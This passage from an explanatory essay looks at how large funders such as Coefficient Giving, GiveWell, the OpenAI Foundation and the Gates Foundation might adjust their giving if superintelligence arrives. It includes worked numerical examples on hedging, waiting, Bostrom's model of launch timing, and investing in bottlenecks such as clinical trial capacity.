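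Other opportunities exist only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could each promise that, if it reaches superintelligence first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share anything. The paper argues that a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20 per cent chance of all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a share to a government is the square root of that share. The guarantee is then worth 0.45 and the gamble only 0.2. A government with an 80 per cent chance of winning would accept a guaranteed 64 per cent, and its rival would accept as little as 4 per cent, so many splits would satisfy both. But if both governments believe they have an 80 per cent chance, each will demand at least 64 per cent and they can't agree.

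Such a deal would face the commitment problem in Fearon's account of war, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the promises credible is very hard. Early rules may also be bad, because people who legislate for digital minds today know very little about them, and their mistakes could also persist.

These objections count against permanent settlements more than against temporary bans, research or training. The safest proposals come under the third condition. One is to give secure access to the best AI models to British and American civil servants working on sensitive subjects, who couldn't easily use them when the paper appeared in 2025. This costs little and would help even if superintelligence never arrived.

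### Keep a spread of causes

A third group expects AI to transform some fields quickly and others slowly, in an order nobody can predict well. This group would therefore judge each project separately and keep supporting many causes. Rethink Priorities defends this approach partly as a hedge. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy continued to matter. One failed forecast about nuclear weapons is weak evidence about AI, but it is a reason not to base every decision on a single prediction.

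The other main argument is that expertise is slow to rebuild and may be useful as advanced AI arrives. A foundation that dismisses its malaria team can't reassemble it in a month. People who run networks for detecting new pathogens would be valuable if AI made biological weapons easier to build.

This position still allows for dropping some existing projects. Häberli (2025), in *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, complains that people outside AI safety often act as if transformative AI weren't coming. He wants people in every cause to ask whether their projects would survive AI that reshapes economies and governments within 10 to 15 years, though he doesn't want them all to change fields.

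The replies to Häberli suggest how people might apply this test. Someone who works on AI safety wrote that if he didn't, he would choose animal welfare projects that produce results within five years. A student put the chance of AI that can do its own research at 25 per cent by 2040 and 50 per cent by 2060. He planned to stay on his current path, because rushing into AI would leave him with shallow skills if such systems arrived late. He would switch if even cautious forecasters came to expect AGI before 2040. Another commenter had asked several people in animal welfare why their standard projects would still matter after transformative AI, and found none of the answers compelling.

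Hedging makes more sense for an investor who fears ruin than for a donor who wants to do the most good in total. If the next dollar does the most good in AI safety, a small donor should give all her money there. A large funder has a better reason to spread its money, because each extra dollar in the same field usually achieves less. Suppose *x* billion dollars spent on AI safety does 3√*x* units of good, and *y* billion spent on health does √*y*. The best split of $10 billion is then $9 billion for safety and $1 billion for health.

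A commenter on the Rethink Priorities post worried that people would use such arguments to justify small changes to what they already do. The commenter would be surprised if the most important causes were nearly the same whether AI came early or late. The case for a spread of causes is much more convincing when funders also close projects that fail the test.

### Save until the effects are clear

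Perhaps donors should invest their money now and decide later how to give it away. This assumes that AI will change the world too much and too unpredictably for today's plans to be very useful, but that some serious problems will remain and money will still help.

The best argument for waiting is that later donors will be richer and better informed. A fund that earns 7 per cent a year grows by 72 per cent in eight years. If its managers also learn enough to do 50 per cent more good with each dollar, waiting multiplies the fund's effect by about 2.6. Waiting then beats giving now if the chance that money can still do good after eight years is above 39 per cent. If the managers learn nothing, that chance has to be above 58 per cent.

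The calculation leaves out what happens to the organisations that would spend the money. A health charity that stops work for eight years loses its nurses, its suppliers and the trust of the villages it served. Suppose it spent $80 million a year before stopping, but can spend only $10 million in its first year back and double that each year. It would not return to its old size until the fourth year. If AI is changing everything quickly by then, the charity's work may matter most while it is still rebuilding.

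Funders who wait also miss early decisions. For example, a funder that waits until the AI race has a clear winner will be too late to help with a power-sharing agreement.

Rethink Priorities adds that uncertainty doesn't automatically count against a plan. If a donor can't tell whether AI will help or harm her project, the two possibilities may cancel out, and her present plan remains her best guess. This argument fails if the possible losses are larger than the possible gains, but it means that those who want to wait need to give a reason.

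Partial waiting is easier to defend. A foundation could save some of its money and keep its teams working on a smaller scale, so they could expand when they knew more.

One of the largest funders in global health has moved the other way. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, distributes much of the wealth of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) announced $175 million for the charities GiveWell chooses. Seven months later, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) raised that nearly sixfold. To spend that much, Coefficient Giving lowered its standard for grants and would now pay about $100 for a year of healthy life, up from about $50.

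Coefficient Giving's main reason for spending sooner on global health was that it expects much more money for the field in the coming years, from its own donors and from others. It wants to fund the best opportunities before they become crowded and to help charities grow enough to absorb the later money. AI was a secondary reason. Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world massively richer and reduce the need for aid, which is a reason to spend a fixed fund sooner.

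Coefficient Giving calls the increase a one-off surge and warns that the later money may never arrive, because it depends on very volatile assets. If those assets collapse, charities that expanded may have to shrink again, but the children they vaccinated in the meantime would keep the benefit.

### Speed up AI and accept the harm

Some people would rather speed up the development of superintelligence and rely on it to repair any damage done on the way. This position assumes the fewest limits on what superintelligence can fix, because the repairs have to work and arrive in time.

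Climate change is the usual example. In 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that the world should commit fully to AI data centres because it would never meet its climate goals anyway. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a 2025 philosophy paper, argues against such bets. It argues that a system with every possible mental ability might calculate its answers too slowly for them to help, while a more limited system might arrive sooner but lack the abilities that the problem needs. In either case, many parties would have to act against their short-term interests, and the solution would have to be effective, quick, affordable and morally acceptable to everyone.

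The point about coordination is sound, and Asia's young coal plants illustrate it. The rest is less convincing. The paper gives no estimate of how long the calculations would take, and its doubts about language models rest mostly on studies from 2024 or earlier, when the systems were much weaker. It also doesn't weigh the harm against the possible help.

A rough comparison favours the data centres. Suppose AI uses an extra 500 terawatt-hours of electricity a year for ten years, somewhat more than all data centres used in 2024, all of it generated from fossil fuels that emit half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. That would add 2.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about three weeks of the world's present emissions. AI would offset this if it brought the end of emissions forward by three weeks. If it used twenty times as much electricity, it would have to bring the end forward by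 more than a year.

Giving up on climate goals would be a far worse trade-off, because removing carbon dioxide later is so expensive. Building AI doesn't require giving up those goals, because governments can insist that new data centres run on clean power.

The greater danger of hurrying is a misaligned superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a formal case for accepting some of that danger. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and notes that 170,000 people die every day. He counts only the interests of people alive now.

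In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. Successful superintelligence would lower everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

That figure depends heavily on how much AI can do for health. If ageing proves hard to treat and superintelligence extends a person's remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk falls to 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the acceptable risk would rise to 67 per cent.

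Stronger limits also reduce the harm from delay. Suppose launching today has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and one person in 40 dies each year while the world waits, as in Bostrom's model. If success brings 1,400 years of life, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if safety research cuts the risk by about 2 percentage points in that year. A cut of about a third of a point is enough if success brings 60 years.

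Limits of pace only sometimes reduce the harm of delaying AI. If every new drug needs two years of trials after AI designs it, delaying AI by a year still delays each cure by a year. But some slow work can continue without superintelligence. If doctors need until year 14 to collect the data for a study of ageing, and AI then needs only days to analyse them, the study finishes at the same time whether superintelligence arrives in year 8 or year 10. A delay in AI may also cause few extra deaths where the obstacle is a legislature that won't pay for HIV drugs.

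In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best plan is often "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they had a system capable of general intelligence, then pause for some months or a few years before putting it to full use. Safety research would progress fastest during that pause, because researchers could study the real system. A medical breakthrough would justify a longer wait. If people were confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years would expose them to no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now.

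He also warns that pauses can backfire. A pause that comes too early may use up public patience, and a pause in one country may move the work to a less careful one. Computing power may keep growing during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. These risks are serious, but they concern badly designed pauses more than delay itself.

Critics mainly object to what the model leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, the statistician Haggstrom faults it for leaving out future generations and consent. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a step. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter argues that people could suffer fates worse than death if a powerful few aligned the AI only to themselves.

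Bostrom answers that he was working out what one part of a more complex ethics implies, and that he wouldn't defend his narrow focus as the correct view, all things considered. He adds that governments care much more about living citizens than about people who may exist in the distant future. His critics reply that someone can care less about future people and still mind whether humanity ends, which is surely true of most people.

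The highest acceptable risk in the model falls from 97 to 49 per cent if we assume that humanity would survive without superintelligence and that each person values humanity's survival as much as another 1,400 years of their own life. If people value it ten times as much, the figure falls to 9 per cent. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though it calls any such estimate very speculative. The case for haste is therefore strongest for people who expect AI to defeat ageing and who care little about what happens after their own lifetimes.

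### Pay for the bottlenecks

The last answer is to spend money on the bottlenecks that will limit what AI can achieve. It assumes that AI will become very good at thinking while trials, regulators, data collection and delivery remain slow. Work on those bottlenecks would then become more valuable as AI improves.

Suppose a country's hospitals and regulators can test and approve five new treatments a year. If researchers produce only four, doubling that capacity achieves nothing. If AI produces 50, doubling the capacity gives patients five more treatments a year, while improving the AI so that it produces 100 gives them no extra ones. Capacity also takes time to build, so a hospital that needs five years to become a good trial site has to start well before the treatments arrive.

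Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* applies this reasoning to global health. The funder invited applications until August 2026 and expected to award $10 million to $30 million. Suggested projects include preparing trial sites and regulators in poorer countries before AI-designed treatments overwhelm them, and running cheaper randomised trials that measure results through mobile-money records or satellite images. Applicants could also check whether a country's digital identity and payment systems could deliver aid after a shock.

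If automation shrinks wages, governments that depend on taxing wages will have less to spend on clinics and schools. Coefficient Giving suggests researching other taxes that a weak administration could still collect, and helping governments that want to redesign their cash payments before many people lose their jobs.

Investments in delivery and data are useful even if superintelligence comes late. A reminder system that brings Cameroonian children back for their fourth dose of malaria vaccine saves lives this year, and a better vaccine could later use the same clinics. GiveWell (2026) is investing in more and better data as its grants grow, which should improve its choices however AI develops. Extra regulatory capacity is a riskier investment, because much of it may go unused if the surge in new drugs never comes.

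The main difficulty is guessing which bottlenecks will last. A donor might spend years training officials to review drug applications, only for AI to review them in an afternoon. She would do better to pay for things that intelligence can't quickly supply, such as long-term health records, legal authority for regulators to accept one another's decisions, and health workers whom patients already trust.

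Money also can't buy some of the things that progress depends on, such as the finance minister's support for the water system in Fukuyama's example. It can help reformers prepare for a political change, though nobody can say when that will come.

### What the largest funders have done

This last idea is new, and Coefficient Giving's spending on it is still relatively small. Even at $30 million, its call for proposals would equal only 3 per cent of its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations. It also funds work on catastrophic risks from AI through a separate programme, so it combines several of the six answers.

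GiveWell is growing quickly within global health. Between February 2025 and January 2026, it approved 131 grants to 69 organisations, more than twice as many of each as in the year before (GiveWell 2026). It raised $616 million in 2025, 49 per cent more than in 2024, and is preparing for the possibility of directing several billion dollars a year, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. It attributes its growth to years of building up its research and to its response to cuts in foreign aid. According to Coefficient Giving, GiveWell lowered its standard for grants in 2026 from eight times to six times as good as its benchmark, which is based on giving cash to poor households.

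The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company OpenAI, announced in October 2025 that it would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Its health plans include open data sets for researchers, which would help with one of the bottlenecks. If it spent $1 billion a year and superintelligence arrived in eight years, it would have spent less than a third of the $25 billion by then. It also has a conflict of interest in the debate over how fast AI should advance, because its wealth consists mainly of shares in OpenAI, which profits when AI advances.

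A new foundation can't spend billions well right away, because it has to hire people who can judge grants, and because large sums attract weak projects and fraud. But while it builds its own staff, it could pass some of the money to experienced grantmakers, as Coefficient Giving does with GiveWell.

The Gates Foundation announced in May 2025 that it would spend $200 billion over 20 years and close at the end of 2045. Bill Gates attributed the deadline to the urgency of present problems, not to a forecast of superintelligence. If the foundation spends evenly and superintelligence arrives in eight years, it will spend more than half of the money afterwards. The foundation is also testing whether AI can improve health care delivery now. In January 2026, the foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million project to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary health clinics in Africa by 2028, starting in Rwanda.
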